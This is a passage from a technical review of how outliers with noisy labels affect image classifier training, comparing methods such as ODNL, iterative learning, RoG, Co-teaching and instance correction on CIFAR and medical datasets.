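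The harm that outliers do through shared weights probably depends on the network as well as the outliers. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* argues that a network can fit outliers with spare capacity, without disturbing the patterns it has learned from clean images. In terms of the formula, the outliers would then activate features that are hardly active for ordinary test images. In Wang and colleagues' seven-layer network, the house numbers evidently shared features with the test images.

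## Can outliers in the training set do any good?

Outliers can raise accuracy, mostly when the training set has another weakness. Extra outliers with random labels have helped networks trained on many mislabelled images, and small numbers of outliers have helped networks trained on very few real images. When the training set is large and correctly labelled, randomly labelled outliers have at best done no harm. Outliers also affect, and sometimes improve, how well a network recognises unfamiliar images at test time.

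### Adding outliers to an intact training set

The main evidence comes from *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*. Wei and colleagues trained a 40-layer network on all of CIFAR-10 plus outliers from the 300K Random Images dataset, each with a fixed random label. They did this first with CIFAR-10's correct labels, then with 40% of the labels randomly wrong. For comparison, they also added synthetic images of the known classes with random labels.

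When the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, the outliers did less harm as their number grew, and eventually none. A large enough set of outliers raised accuracy above what the network reached without them when 40% of the labels were wrong. The added known-class images lowered accuracy in both cases, and made results vary much more from run to run when the labels were correct.

Larger sets of outliers did less harm, and the main difference was that each outlier was repeated less often. Outliers made up half of every training step, so the network processed about 10 million of them over 200 epochs. Each outlier would appear about 2,000 times if they came from a set of 5,000, but only about 33 times if they came from a set of 300,000.

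### Redrawing the labels

Wei and colleagues turned this into a training method called ODNL (open-set regularization with dynamic noisy labels). In each training step, ODNL draws a new random label for every outlier and then reduces

loss = L_train + w · L_out,

where L_train is the cross-entropy on the original images with their given labels, L_out is the cross-entropy on the outliers with their newly drawn labels, and w is a weight. The changing labels prevent memorisation even if the set of outliers is small. ODNL makes no attempt to find or correct the wrong labels in the original training set.

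The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the last five epochs and five runs:

| Noise in the original training set | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, ODNL | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, ODNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% random wrong labels | 86.93 | 91.06 | 64.87 | 68.82 |
| 50% random wrong labels | 69.48 | 82.50 | 48.55 | 54.08 |
| 40% of a class given one wrong label (five classes only in CIFAR-10) | 78.34 | 90.00 | 48.77 | 58.61 |
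| 40% wrong labels that depend on the image | 68.39 | 85.37 | 53.94 | 62.45 |
| 40% of images replaced by CIFAR-100 outliers | 88.45 | 91.47 | – | – |

In the last row, the network trains on two groups of outliers, the 20,000 CIFAR-100 images with fixed labels and the images from 300K Random Images with changing labels. Adding the second group raised accuracy by 3 points, even though it increased the share of outliers in the training data.

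ODNL helped less when combined with methods that already resist wrong labels. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss images for each other, gained only 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 with 50% wrong labels. On Clothing1M, whose wrong labels are real, ODNL raised the accuracy of plain training from 70.17% to 72.47% at the best epoch and from 68.23% to 72.38% at the last one. Much of its benefit there came from preventing accuracy from falling late in training.

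### Spare capacity or random jolts?

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. One builds on Arpit and colleagues' idea that a network of fixed size takes longer to memorise a larger training set. Outliers with random labels give the network more to memorise and so leave less capacity for the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 images. In the experiment with fixed labels, the network did fit CIFAR-10's wrong labels more slowly when there were more outliers.

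The other explanation concerns the gradients. When ODNL draws a label at random from k classes, the average gradient for the score of class c is

p(c | x) − 1/k.

The average gradient from an outlier is zero when the network gives every class the same probability, but each randomly drawn label still pushes one class score up and the others down. The outliers therefore keep pushing the weights in random directions, even after the network has learned the best available answer for them.

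Wei and colleagues argue that these jolts steer training away from sharp minima, settings of the weights where a small change raises the loss steeply. Networks in flatter minima usually do better on new images. Plots of the loss around the trained weights showed a flat minimum for ODNL and a sharp one for plain training.

Outlier Exposure, another method that trains on outliers, helps to separate the effect of the average gradient from the effect of the randomness. Its target for each outlier is an equal probability for every class, which gives exactly the average gradient above without the randomness. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random wrong labels, plain training reached 77.87% accuracy, Outlier Exposure 78.12% and ODNL 86.29%. The push towards equal probabilities therefore explains almost none of ODNL's gain.

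This comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. "Give equal probabilities to anything unfamiliar" is a simple rule that takes up little capacity, so the spare-capacity explanation also predicts that Outlier Exposure won't help. SLN, a method that adds random noise to the labels of the original images, also leads to a flat minimum. Combining it with ODNL raised accuracy further, which is weak evidence that the outliers contribute something besides random noise. But SLN may have added too little noise on its own.

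### Blending outliers with known-class images

According to Wei and colleagues, outliers work better than known-class images because their gradients don't conflict with those from the original training set. To test this, they blended the two kinds of image pixel by pixel:

blended image = (1 − α) · outlier + α · known-class image.

One experiment with ODNL blended outlier images with known-class images, where α = 0 gives a pure outlier and α = 1 gives a pure known-class image. Each blend got a new random label every time it was used. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random wrong labels, accuracy was highest with pure outliers.

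The gradient formula suggests why. Suppose that the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat". If the picture's label is drawn at random from ten classes, the average gradient for the "cat" score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training then strongly lowers that score, which works against what the network learns from correctly labelled cats. If the network instead gives an outlier equal probabilities for all ten classes, the average gradient is zero. Outliers can still interfere through shared features, so Wei and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call the outliers' gradients "conflict-free".

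Whether the images were outliers mattered more than which outliers they were. Plain training scored about 78% in this setting. Even pure Gaussian noise raised accuracy by about 2 points, and natural images raised it by about 4. That is still about 4 points below the 86.29% that ODNL achieved with the same natural images in the main experiment. The gap may be due to a different weight w, since the blending experiment used 1 and the best value for random wrong labels on CIFAR-10 was 2.5. If so, tuning w matters more than choosing between natural images and noise.

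### Why the earlier losses still stand

These results are consistent with the accuracy losses in the early comparisons, where outliers replaced clean images. Those experiments removed up to 60% of the correctly labelled images, whereas ODNL keeps them all. The early experiments also measured accuracy against a network trained on clean data, while ODNL's gains are over a network already damaged by wrong labels. On clean CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that adding outliers with fixed labels at best did no harm.

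Rolnick and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with this, because they also added outliers to an intact CIFAR-10 and accuracy still fell. Their network had six layers, while Wei and colleagues' had 40, so it may have had less spare capacity for the outliers. Repetition could also matter, because in an ordinary run of 100 or 200 epochs, each outlier appears 100 or 200 times with the same label, three to six times as often as each of the 300,000 random images.

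### A few outliers when real images are scarce

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that the same kind of outlier can help in small numbers and hurt in large ones. They use "out-of-distribution" more broadly than most work on label noise, and include correctly labeled pictures of the known classes that have been rotated or blurred. In their experiment closest to open-set noise, a network learns to tell birds from cats using a training set that also contains ships and trucks, one class labeled as birds and the other as cats.

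They explain the effect with a one-dimensional example. Two classes have measurements centred on −μ and +μ, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two average values in the training set. The ideal boundary is at 0. Now add m samples from a second source, in which both classes are shifted to the right by Δ, to the n samples from the real task. If every class has a spread of σ, the expected squared error of the boundary is

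(mΔ / (n + m))² + σ² / (n + m).

The first term is the bias, which grows as the shifted samples pull the boundary to the right. The second is the variance, which shrinks because the averages are taken over more samples. At first the variance can fall faster than the bias grows. In one case with 100 real samples and a shift of 1.6, the error was lowest with 28 shifted samples.

Networks behaved similarly. For several pairs of two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, adding a few images from one task to the other's training set lowered the error, but adding many raised it. When the added images were ships and trucks, data augmentation and pretraining lowered the error overall, but it still rose as more were added. Choosing the training settings on a validation set with no outliers didn't prevent the rise either.

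The benefit depends on having little real data. The bird-and-cat experiment with ships and trucks used only 100 real images. With many real images, the variance is already small, so extra out-of-distribution samples mostly add bias. De Silva and colleagues found that the initial improvement weakened or disappeared as they added real images. CIFAR-10 at a 40% noise rate still has about 3,000 correctly labelled images per class, so the benefit is probably small there.

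If we knew which images were outliers, we could give them less weight instead of deleting them. De Silva and colleagues minimised

α · (average loss on real images) + (1 − α) · (average loss on outliers)

and searched for the best α. It came out very close to 1 but never exactly 1, so the outliers always helped slightly. However, the search needs a set of real images for validation as well as knowledge of which training images are outliers, and a noisy dataset usually provides neither.

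### Lookalikes with fitting labels

ODNL works because its labels are unrelated to the images, but outliers can also help when they resemble a known class and carry its label. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* treated 80% of a dataset's classes as known and the rest as unknown. When dogs were unknown, a network trained on the known CIFAR-10 classes labelled nearly all the dog images as cats. The researchers then added the outliers that the network classified most confidently to the training set, with their predicted labels, and trained again. Accuracy on the known classes rose on CIFAR-10 and rose more on Tiny ImageNet.

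When dog images are labelled "cat", the class grows to include dogs, an effect called class expansion. Dogs have fur, paws and faces, so their images give the network more examples of features that separate cats from trucks. The test set contained only known classes, so confusing dogs with cats did not lower the network's test accuracy. In use, though, the network might well be given a picture of a dog, which it has learned to label as a cat.

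### Reusing outliers in medical images

ODNL needs an extra collection of outliers. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Open-set Noisy Samples Against Label Noise*, instead use the outliers already in the training set. Their method, ENCOFA, works in four steps:

1. It sorts the training images into probably clean and probably noisy ones by their loss.
2. It marks a noisy image as an outlier if its features lie far from those of the clean images.
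3. It gives each remaining noisy image a new label based on the network's predictions, and each outlier a random label that changes during training.
4. It adds a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in the network's feature space and pushes other classes away, with all outliers counted as one extra class.

ENCOFA also creates variants of the outliers by swapping some of their less class-specific features with those of other images in the batch.

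They tested it on 5,000 microscope images of colon tissue, with five types of tissue as known classes and debris, fat and background as outliers. At a 40% noise rate, accuracy depended on how much of the noise was open-set:

| Share of the noise that is open-set | Plain training (%) | ENCOFA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63.20 | 91.73 |
| 50% | 70.08 | 91.57 |
| 75% | 76.69 | 92.10 |

Plain training improved by 13 points as outliers replaced mislabelled images, which agrees with most of the CIFAR evidence. ENCOFA did about equally well on all three mixtures, though Liao and colleagues adjusted its settings for each.

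These scores don't show how much the outliers contributed. In the first mixture, accuracy fell from 87.20% to 86.19% when ENCOFA gave outliers random labels. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop to mislabelled tissue images that also got random labels because ENCOFA misidentified them as outliers. Adding the contrastive loss then raised accuracy to 90.93%, and adding feature swapping raised it to 91.73%. Both the 1-point drop and the final 0.8-point gain are within the variation between runs. The step-by-step comparison doesn't test the contrastive loss without the random labels, so the loss may account for nearly all of the improvement.

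ENCOFA graded diabetic eye disease into five levels with 60.18% accuracy on real photographs of the retina, where an estimated 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. Plain training reached 46.57%, and the best competing method reached 57.92%. The journal version, *Unleashing the potential of open-set noisy samples against label noise* (2025), adds a second synthetic dataset and reports that ENCOFA beat six other methods.

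### Effects on OOD detection

A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail to detect images from outside its classes. The simplest form of OOD detection takes the highest probability that the network gives to any class and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar image. AUC, the area under the ROC curve (also written AUROC), measures how well such a score separates outliers from known-class images. It is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a lower score than a randomly chosen known-class image. Suppose three known-class images have top probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers have 0.7 and 0.3. The outlier has the lower value in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

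Feng and colleagues measured AUC on CIFAR100-O for networks trained with cross-entropy:

| Labels of the outliers | 10% noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (easy noise) | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.754 |
| Most similar class (hard noise) | 0.770 | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.664 |

At 40% noise, accuracy was 11.5 points higher with hard noise than with easy noise, but AUC was 0.09 lower. A tiger labelled "leopard" does little harm to the network's recognition of leopards, but it trains the network to make confident predictions on tigers. The loss functions designed for wrong labels didn't help. At 40% hard noise, AUC fell to 0.651 with SCE and 0.639 with GCE.

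Easy noise can also improve detection. When Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, AUC rose steadily as they added open-set noise. They leave the cause for later work. A likely explanation is that, unlike a full network, a linear classifier can't memorise each outlier's label, so it learns equal probabilities instead of becoming confident about outliers.

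ODNL prevents that memorisation by changing the labels, and its detection results fit this account. Wei and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% random wrong labels and tested on ten sets of outliers, including house numbers, textures and artificial noise:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Outliers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.87 | 0.546 | 92.01 |
| Outlier Exposure | 78.12 | 0.942 | 24.91 |
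| ODNL | 86.29 | 0.967 | 13.43 |

The last column is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the known-class images. After plain training, the detector was barely better than guessing. Outlier Exposure fixed most of this without improving accuracy, so training the model towards equal probabilities on outliers is evidently enough for detection. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, Outlier Exposure and ODNL both had an average AUC of 0.986, against 0.908 for plain training. The hardest test outliers to detect were CIFAR-100 images, on which ODNL's AUC was 0.885 with noisy labels.

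Outliers with misleading similarities to a known class need a different treatment. *Visual Out-of-Distribution Detection in Open-Set Noisy Environments* (He, 2024) studies asymmetric open-set noise, in which many outliers share incidental features, such as a background, with some of the known-class images. Training on such outliers makes unfamiliar images much harder to identify. The proposed method, ACRE, sorts the training set into easy known-class images, hard known-class images and probable outliers, then uses adversarial training to make the network rely less on the incidental features. It also trains a classifier with an extra class, which gives probable outliers a suitable label. The detector uses the probability of this class as part of its score.

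Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* that a network's accuracy after training on noisy labels is a poor guide to how well it detects out-of-distribution images. They compared seven robust training methods. On CIFAR-100 with 50% random wrong labels, ProMix had the highest accuracy, 79.3%, but its AUC for detecting clearly different images, such as house numbers and textures, was only 0.639. UNICON had an accuracy of 77.6% and an AUC of 0.761. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, RRL classified 93.9% of the test images correctly, yet it was slightly worse than guessing at telling them from CIFAR-100 images. The study's synthetic noise is entirely closed-set, and it also used datasets with real labelling errors, so the results don't measure the effect of outliers in the training set.

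Mao and colleagues trace the problem to known-class images that the network misclassifies with low confidence. These images' scores overlap with those of outliers, so a threshold can't separate the two groups. For one method, DivideMix, the AUC for distinguishing misclassified images from outliers fell from about 0.71 after training on clean labels to about 0.50 after training on noisy ones, even though the number of misclassified images went down.

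One partial remedy generates artificial outliers during training, in the form of feature values near the boundaries between classes, and teaches the network to score them differently from trusted images. Adding it to the PSSCL method on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric closed-set noise raised AUC on clearly different images from 0.875 to 0.937 and accuracy by 0.5 points. Most results in the benchmark come from a single run, so the accuracy gain could easily be chance, but AUC also rose in every other CIFAR-10 setting reported, by 0.024 to 0.136.

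## How do robust training methods limit the damage from outliers?

The methods that help most against outliers reduce the influence of suspicious images, either by giving them less weight or by leaving them out of training. Methods that try to work out the correct label usually help much less, because an outlier has no correct label among the known classes. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches with their seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a 40% noise rate:

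| Method | Random wrong labels (%) | CIFAR-100 outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.38 | 62.92 |
| Backward correction | 75.18 | 55.97 |
| Forward correction | 77.81 | 64.18 |
| Bootstrapping | 69.50 | 62.11 |
| Iterative learning | 78.15 | 79.28 |

Backward, Forward and bootstrapping all assume that every image belongs to a known class. They improved accuracy by 7 to 15 points over plain training when images were mislabelled, but with outliers only Forward beat plain training, by 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues' own method, iterative learning, does not make this assumption and improved accuracy by about 16 points with either kind of noise.

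### Correcting the loss

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, proposed Forward and Backward correction. Both use a transition matrix T. Suppose that there are three known classes, and that annotators label 40% of cats as dogs but make no other mistakes:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
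| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forward correction converts the network's class probabilities into label probabilities before computing the loss. If 40% of cat images are mislabelled "dog" and dog images are always labelled correctly, the predicted probability of the label "dog" is 0.4·q(cat) + q(dog), where q is the network's output. When the network is certain that an image labelled "dog" shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.9, whereas plain cross-entropy would give an infinite loss. Training therefore puts much less pressure on the network to memorise the wrong label.

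Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. In this example, it changes only the loss for images labelled "cat", which becomes 1.67·loss(cat) − 0.67·loss(dog). Averaged over the labels that real cats receive, this gives

0.6 × [1.67·loss(cat) − 0.67·loss(dog)] + 0.4 × loss(dog) = loss(cat),

which is the loss with correct labels. Patrini and colleagues prove that this works for any invertible T. They also prove that the best classifier under Forward correction is the same as the best one for clean labels.

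Now add house numbers to the training set, with one third of them under each label. The best that plain training can do is to give each class a probability of one third. Under Forward correction, the label probabilities should be one third each, so the class probabilities must satisfy

0.6·q(cat) = 1/3, 0.4·q(cat) + q(dog) = 1/3, q(ship) = 1/3.

The solution is 0.56 for "cat", 0.11 for "dog" and 0.33 for "ship", and Backward correction gives the same answer. Both corrections therefore train the network to classify house numbers as cats, even though T describes the real cats, dogs and ships perfectly.

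T is usually unknown, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it by first training a network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find an image that the network assigns to that class with very high probability. They treat this image as a perfect example of the class and use the network's probabilities for it as the class's row of T. Then they train again with the corrected loss.

If outliers are the only noise, every image from a known class is labelled correctly. The true matrix for the known classes then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both corrections reduce to plain training. Lee and Chung's results are consistent with this: Forward scored within 0.15 points of plain training in all six of their open-set settings. This is weak evidence, though, because Forward gained at most 2.5 points even on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images in the same study.

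Backward scored 7 points lower than plain training in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so its estimated matrix was probably wrong. Patrini and colleagues warn that inverting T can cause numerical problems and that the corrected loss can become negative. In the example above, the network can lower the loss for a "cat" label indefinitely by reducing the probability it assigns to "dog".

Estimating T can fail even without outliers. Patrini and colleagues moved 60% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to a related class. Forward reached 68.4% accuracy with the true T but only 15.9% with the estimated T, slightly below the 17.1% from plain training.

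Networks can still overfit with a corrected loss, so *Label Noise* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss. When labels are noisy, a classifier can't reduce its average loss below a certain value without memorising labels. The same applies to outliers. If randomly labelled outliers make up 40% of a CIFAR-10 training set, a classifier that is perfect on the CIFAR-10 images and gives all ten classes equal probability on the outliers has an average loss of 0.4 × log 10, or about 0.92. A training loss below that means the network has memorised some of the outliers' labels.

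### Mixing labels with predictions

Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, replace each training target with a mixture:

target = β · given label + (1 − β) · network's prediction.

The soft version uses the network's probabilities as the prediction, and the hard version uses only the most probable class. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this kind of method label refurbishment.

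Bootstrapping trains the network on a mixture of the given label and its own prediction. If the network classifies a cat labelled "dog" as a cat, this moves the target towards the correct class. But if it classifies a picture of the digit 7 labelled "airplane" as a ship, hard bootstrapping with β = 0.8 gives a target of 0.8 for "airplane" and 0.2 for "ship", and both are wrong. Reed and colleagues note that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to ordinary training with an added term that encourages confident predictions. That is a problem for the digit, because the best output is an equal probability for every class.

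Mixing can still help. D2L, a later method of this type, changes the proportions of the mixture during training. It had the highest accuracy in four of Lee and Chung's six open-set settings. With 40% CIFAR-100 outliers, it reached 85.32%, compared with 82.64% for plain training. Lee and Chung note that D2L gives the original labels a large weight early on. As that weight falls, the targets move closer to the network's own predictions, which probably slows memorisation. If the network by then gives an image of a house number roughly equal probabilities across the classes, the new target will be fairly even too, so D2L may work on outliers without ever finding a correct label.

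### Iterative learning

Wang and colleagues look for suspicious images by comparing the features of images that have the same label. Real airplanes should have similar features, while most other pictures labelled "airplane" should lie further away. The method runs in a loop:

1. Train the network for two epochs.
2. Give every image an outlier score based on its features just before the softmax layer.
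3. Add the scores from all rounds so far, rescale the total to between 0 and 1, and mark images above 0.5 as suspects.
4. Train for ten more epochs with a loss that treats suspects differently, then return to step 2.

The score is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the space around an image is with how crowded it is around the image's neighbours. The first step is to find the image's k nearest neighbours and measure the distance to each one. If a neighbour is closer than its own distance to its kth neighbour, the calculation uses that larger distance instead, which makes the score less sensitive to small differences. The image's local density is 1 divided by the average of these distances, and

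LOF = average density of the neighbours / density of the image.

A typical image has a score of about 1. An image with a density of 0.2 whose neighbours average 0.6 has a score of 3.

Wang and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours, to half the class size, which is 2,500 for CIFAR-10. At 40% noise, about 2,000 of the images labelled "airplane" are outliers. Even if these formed one tight cluster, each outlier's neighbours would include about 500 real airplanes, so the cluster could not be mistaken for an ordinary dense region. This would no longer hold if outliers made up more than half of the class. Wang and colleagues tested noise rates up to 50%.

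The training loss has two parts. One is cross-entropy, which gives unsuspected images a weight of 1 and suspects a weight of 1 minus their score, so a suspect with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1. Wang and colleagues keep some weight on suspects because a few will be unusual but correctly labelled images, which can be especially informative.

The other part is a contrastive loss, computed on pairs of images whose features are a distance D apart:

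- ½D² for two unsuspected images with the same label
- ½ max(0, α − D) for two images from different classes, or for a suspect and an unsuspected image

The first formula pulls images of the same class together. The second pushes pairs at least α apart. Pairs of suspects have no contrastive loss, because their true classes are unknown. Separating the features of house numbers from those of airplanes should also reduce the harm that outliers do through shared weights.

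### Which parts of iterative learning matter?

Wang and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method and trained again with CIFAR-100 outliers:

| Version | 20% noise (%) | 40% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.96 | 79.28 |
| Suspects have full weight in the cross-entropy | 76.97 | 74.45 |
| Suspects have no weight in the cross-entropy | 79.27 | 76.03 |
| Suspects deleted, no contrastive loss | 76.22 | 68.40 |
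| Suspects become a new class, no contrastive loss | 78.34 | 73.11 |
| Detection runs only once | 77.52 | 70.31 |
| No detection or reweighting | 76.17 | 63.50 |

At 40% noise, accuracy drops from 79.28% to 68.40% when the method deletes suspect images and also omits the contrastive loss. When it keeps the contrastive loss but gives suspect images no weight in the cross-entropy, accuracy is 76.03%. Ignoring the suspect images' labels therefore accounts for about 3.3 points of the drop, and removing the contrastive loss accounts for the other 7.6.

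Even without the contrastive loss, putting suspected outliers in a new class gave accuracy 4.7 points higher than deleting them. The extra class probably has part of the same effect as the contrastive loss, because the network has to learn features that separate the suspected outliers from the known classes. The contrastive loss helped little without detection, raising accuracy only 0.6 points over plain training.

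The contrastive loss and the detection support each other, since better features make outliers easier to find. This could explain why detecting outliers only once lowered accuracy by 9 points at 40% noise. Wang and colleagues estimate that computing the scores takes about 2% of the training time. On their 200-class version of ImageNet with 20% outliers, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.51% to 70.29%, while the best competing method reached 66.54%.

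### Replacing the classifier after training

Lee and colleagues leave training unchanged and replace the network's final classifier afterwards. They had noticed that even after training on wrong labels, the features of correctly labelled images form clusters, with mislabelled images scattered outside them. Their method, RoG (robust generative classifier), describes each class with a Gaussian distribution. Every class has its own mean, μ, and all classes share a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the features vary around the mean. If the classes are equally common, RoG assigns an image with features f to the class with the smallest

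(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the features vary a lot.

Outliers can distort the mean and covariance, so Lee and colleagues estimate both from only some of the images. They use the minimum covariance determinant, a method that looks for the most compact subset of a given size. The determinant of the covariance matrix measures the volume that a set of points occupies. Finding the best subset exactly would take too long, so they approximate it for each class:

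1. Choose a random subset of (N + d + 1)/2 images, rounded down, where N is the number of images with that label and d is the number of features.
2. Compute the subset's mean and covariance.
3. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from that mean to all N images.
4. Replace the subset with the same number of images, choosing the closest ones, and compute the mean and covariance again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the determinant stops shrinking, or for at most two rounds in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

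RoG then combines the covariances of the classes into one. With 5,000 images and 300 features, for example, each subset would contain 2,650 images.

Lee and colleagues prove that the estimated mean approaches the true class mean as the training set grows, while the mean of all the images stays wrong by an amount proportional to the share of outliers. The proof assumes that outliers are more widely scattered than clean images, and that their share is smaller than the share left out of the subset. In the example, outliers would have to make up less than 47% of the class.

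In RoG's open-set test, about 3,000 of the 5,000 images in each class (60%) were outliers, so a subset of 2,650 would have to include at least 650 of them. The theorem's guarantee doesn't apply at that level, but RoG still raised accuracy from 79.01% to 83.37% when the outliers came from CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee the method works but doesn't imply that it fails without them. If the outliers are widely scattered, a subset that contains some of them can still have a mean close to the true one.

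RoG also combines Gaussian classifiers from several layers of the network, and the open-set test doesn't show how much this contributes. Lee and colleagues did separate the effects for the same network with 60% random wrong labels:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original softmax | 55.42 |
| Gaussians fitted to all images | 60.14 |
| Gaussians fitted to the compact subsets | 67.67 |
| Compact subsets, several layers combined | 75.45 |

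Choosing compact subsets and combining layers each added nearly 8 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that earlier layers help because wrong labels change their features less. However, RoG can't repair features that outliers have already damaged. It can also lower accuracy when the labels are clean, as it did on CIFAR-100, where the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 75.69% to 72.67%.

### Training on low-loss images

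Small-loss selection discards suspicious images during training. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks at once. For each batch, each network picks the images on which it has the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. With a noise rate of τ, the share of each batch kept in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1).

At 40% noise, the networks keep 96% of each batch in the first epoch, 80% in the fifth and 60% from the tenth onwards. Selection has to become strict before the networks memorise the noise. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) found that a network trained the standard way had memorised almost all of the wrong labels by epoch 50.

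Han and colleagues use two networks because a single network that selects its own training images can reinforce its mistakes. The two networks start from different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes, and each can catch some that the other would miss.

Outliers with random labels tend to keep a high loss early in training. A house number has no visible feature that predicts its random label, so its loss tends to stay around 2.3 until the network memorises it, while the loss of a real airplane can quickly fall to 0.1. Lee and Chung similarly argue that networks have difficulty learning useful patterns from outliers during the first epochs.

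The argument is weaker when an outlier resembles the class it is labelled as. A wolf labelled "dog" can quickly reach a low loss, so small-loss selection will keep many such outliers, though they probably do less harm.

Lee and Chung add a second check. They expect the loss of a memorised image to rise when the network changes slightly, while the loss of an image that fits a general pattern should stay low. After ten epochs of plain training, their method keeps only the images that have a low loss under several versions of the network. They tried three ways to obtain these versions:

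- LNEC trains several networks from different starting points.
- LSEC makes several predictions with one network, using dropout to vary them.
- LTEC compares the current epoch with earlier ones, usually the previous four.

LTEC was the most accurate of the three on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. It is also cheap, because it only has to store which images had a low loss in earlier epochs. The table compares final accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise:

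| Method | Each class's errors share one wrong label (%) | CIFAR-100 outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.50 | 82.64 |
| Co-teaching | 79.53 | 86.18 |
| LTEC | 86.36 | 86.37 |

LTEC beat Co-teaching by nearly 7 points when the training set contained mislabelled images, but by only 0.2 points when it contained outliers. If few outliers have a low loss, LTEC's second check has few left to remove.

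When LTEC used a stricter check that required a low loss in every earlier epoch, its accuracy on the mislabelled images in the table fell from 86.36% to 77.30% because too few images remained. Both methods need an estimate of the noise rate, and Co-teaching is more sensitive to errors in it. With 60% random wrong labels, underestimating the rate by a tenth lowered Co-teaching's accuracy from 75.01% to 70.47% and LTEC's from 80.38% to 77.98%. Overestimating it by a tenth raised Co-teaching's accuracy to 79.15%, probably because the benefit of removing more wrong labels outweighed the loss of some correct ones.

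Small-loss selection, which discards high-loss images, can also work well without a contrastive loss. *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* tested a version of MentorNet in which one network selects its own low-loss images. With a seven-layer network and 40% CIFAR-100 outliers, it reached 79.17% accuracy, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' full method and nearly 11 points above their version that deletes suspected outliers. Although the training procedures differed, Wang and colleagues' deletion version probably scored low more because of how it selected images than because it deleted them. Zhao and colleagues still used sample selection as part of their method in 2025.

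### Changing the image to fit its label

*Instance Correction* argues that discarding outliers wastes information. A wolf labelled "dog" has ears, eyes and legs that could help a network recognise dogs. Its method therefore keeps the label and alters the image.

The method first uses small-loss selection to train a network and divide the training set into selected and rejected images. It then makes small changes to each rejected image until the network assigns it to the class on its label. This is a targeted adversarial attack, which researchers normally use to fool classifiers. Each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a wolf still looks like a wolf to a person. Training continues on the selected and altered images, with a weight that controls the balance between them.

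The reasoning is that images contain both features that people recognise, such as ears, and faint patterns that networks can use but people can't interpret. The attack mainly changes the faint patterns, so the altered wolf has a dog's faint patterns and keeps its useful visible features. This reasoning is less convincing for a house number labelled "dog", which shares no visible features with a dog.

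Instance correction produced small and inconsistent gains on borrowed images. The paper added it to MentorNet and to another selection method, S2E, and tested both with three outlier sources at noise rates from 20% to 80%. Accuracy rose in 15 of the 24 comparisons. At 40% noise it rose in all six, by 0.3 to 1.1 points, but at 80% the results ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.5. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs.

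The gains were much larger on damaged CIFAR-10 images. When 80% of the training images had most of their pixels turned black or white, instance correction raised MentorNet's accuracy from 29.75% to 64.75%. But training on the rejected images without altering them, starting from a network trained with S2E, reached 69.54%. S2E with instance correction reached 71.05%, only 1.5 points more. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the rejected images at all. A truck that has lost most of its pixels may still be recognisable, and the image needs no correction if it is labelled "truck".

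## Can a method tell outliers from mislabelled images?

Several signals separate outliers fairly well from mislabelled images of the known classes when the outliers carry random labels. Most of those signals fail on hard open-set noise, where each outlier carries the label of the class it most resembles, because a network responds to a tiger labelled "leopard" much as it does to a real leopard.

Telling outliers from mislabelled images matters because relabelling can correct a mislabelled image but not an outlier. CIFAR80N-O with 50% symmetric noise has 20,000 correctly labelled images, 20,000 mislabelled ones and 10,000 outliers. A method that deletes every noisy image trains on 20,000 images, while one that deletes only the outliers and corrects the wrong labels trains on 40,000. If a method mistakes a mislabelled cat for an outlier and deletes it, it loses one example. If it relabels a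 house number as a ship, the wrong label now agrees with the network's own prediction, so later checks are less likely to catch it.

### Confidence and agreement

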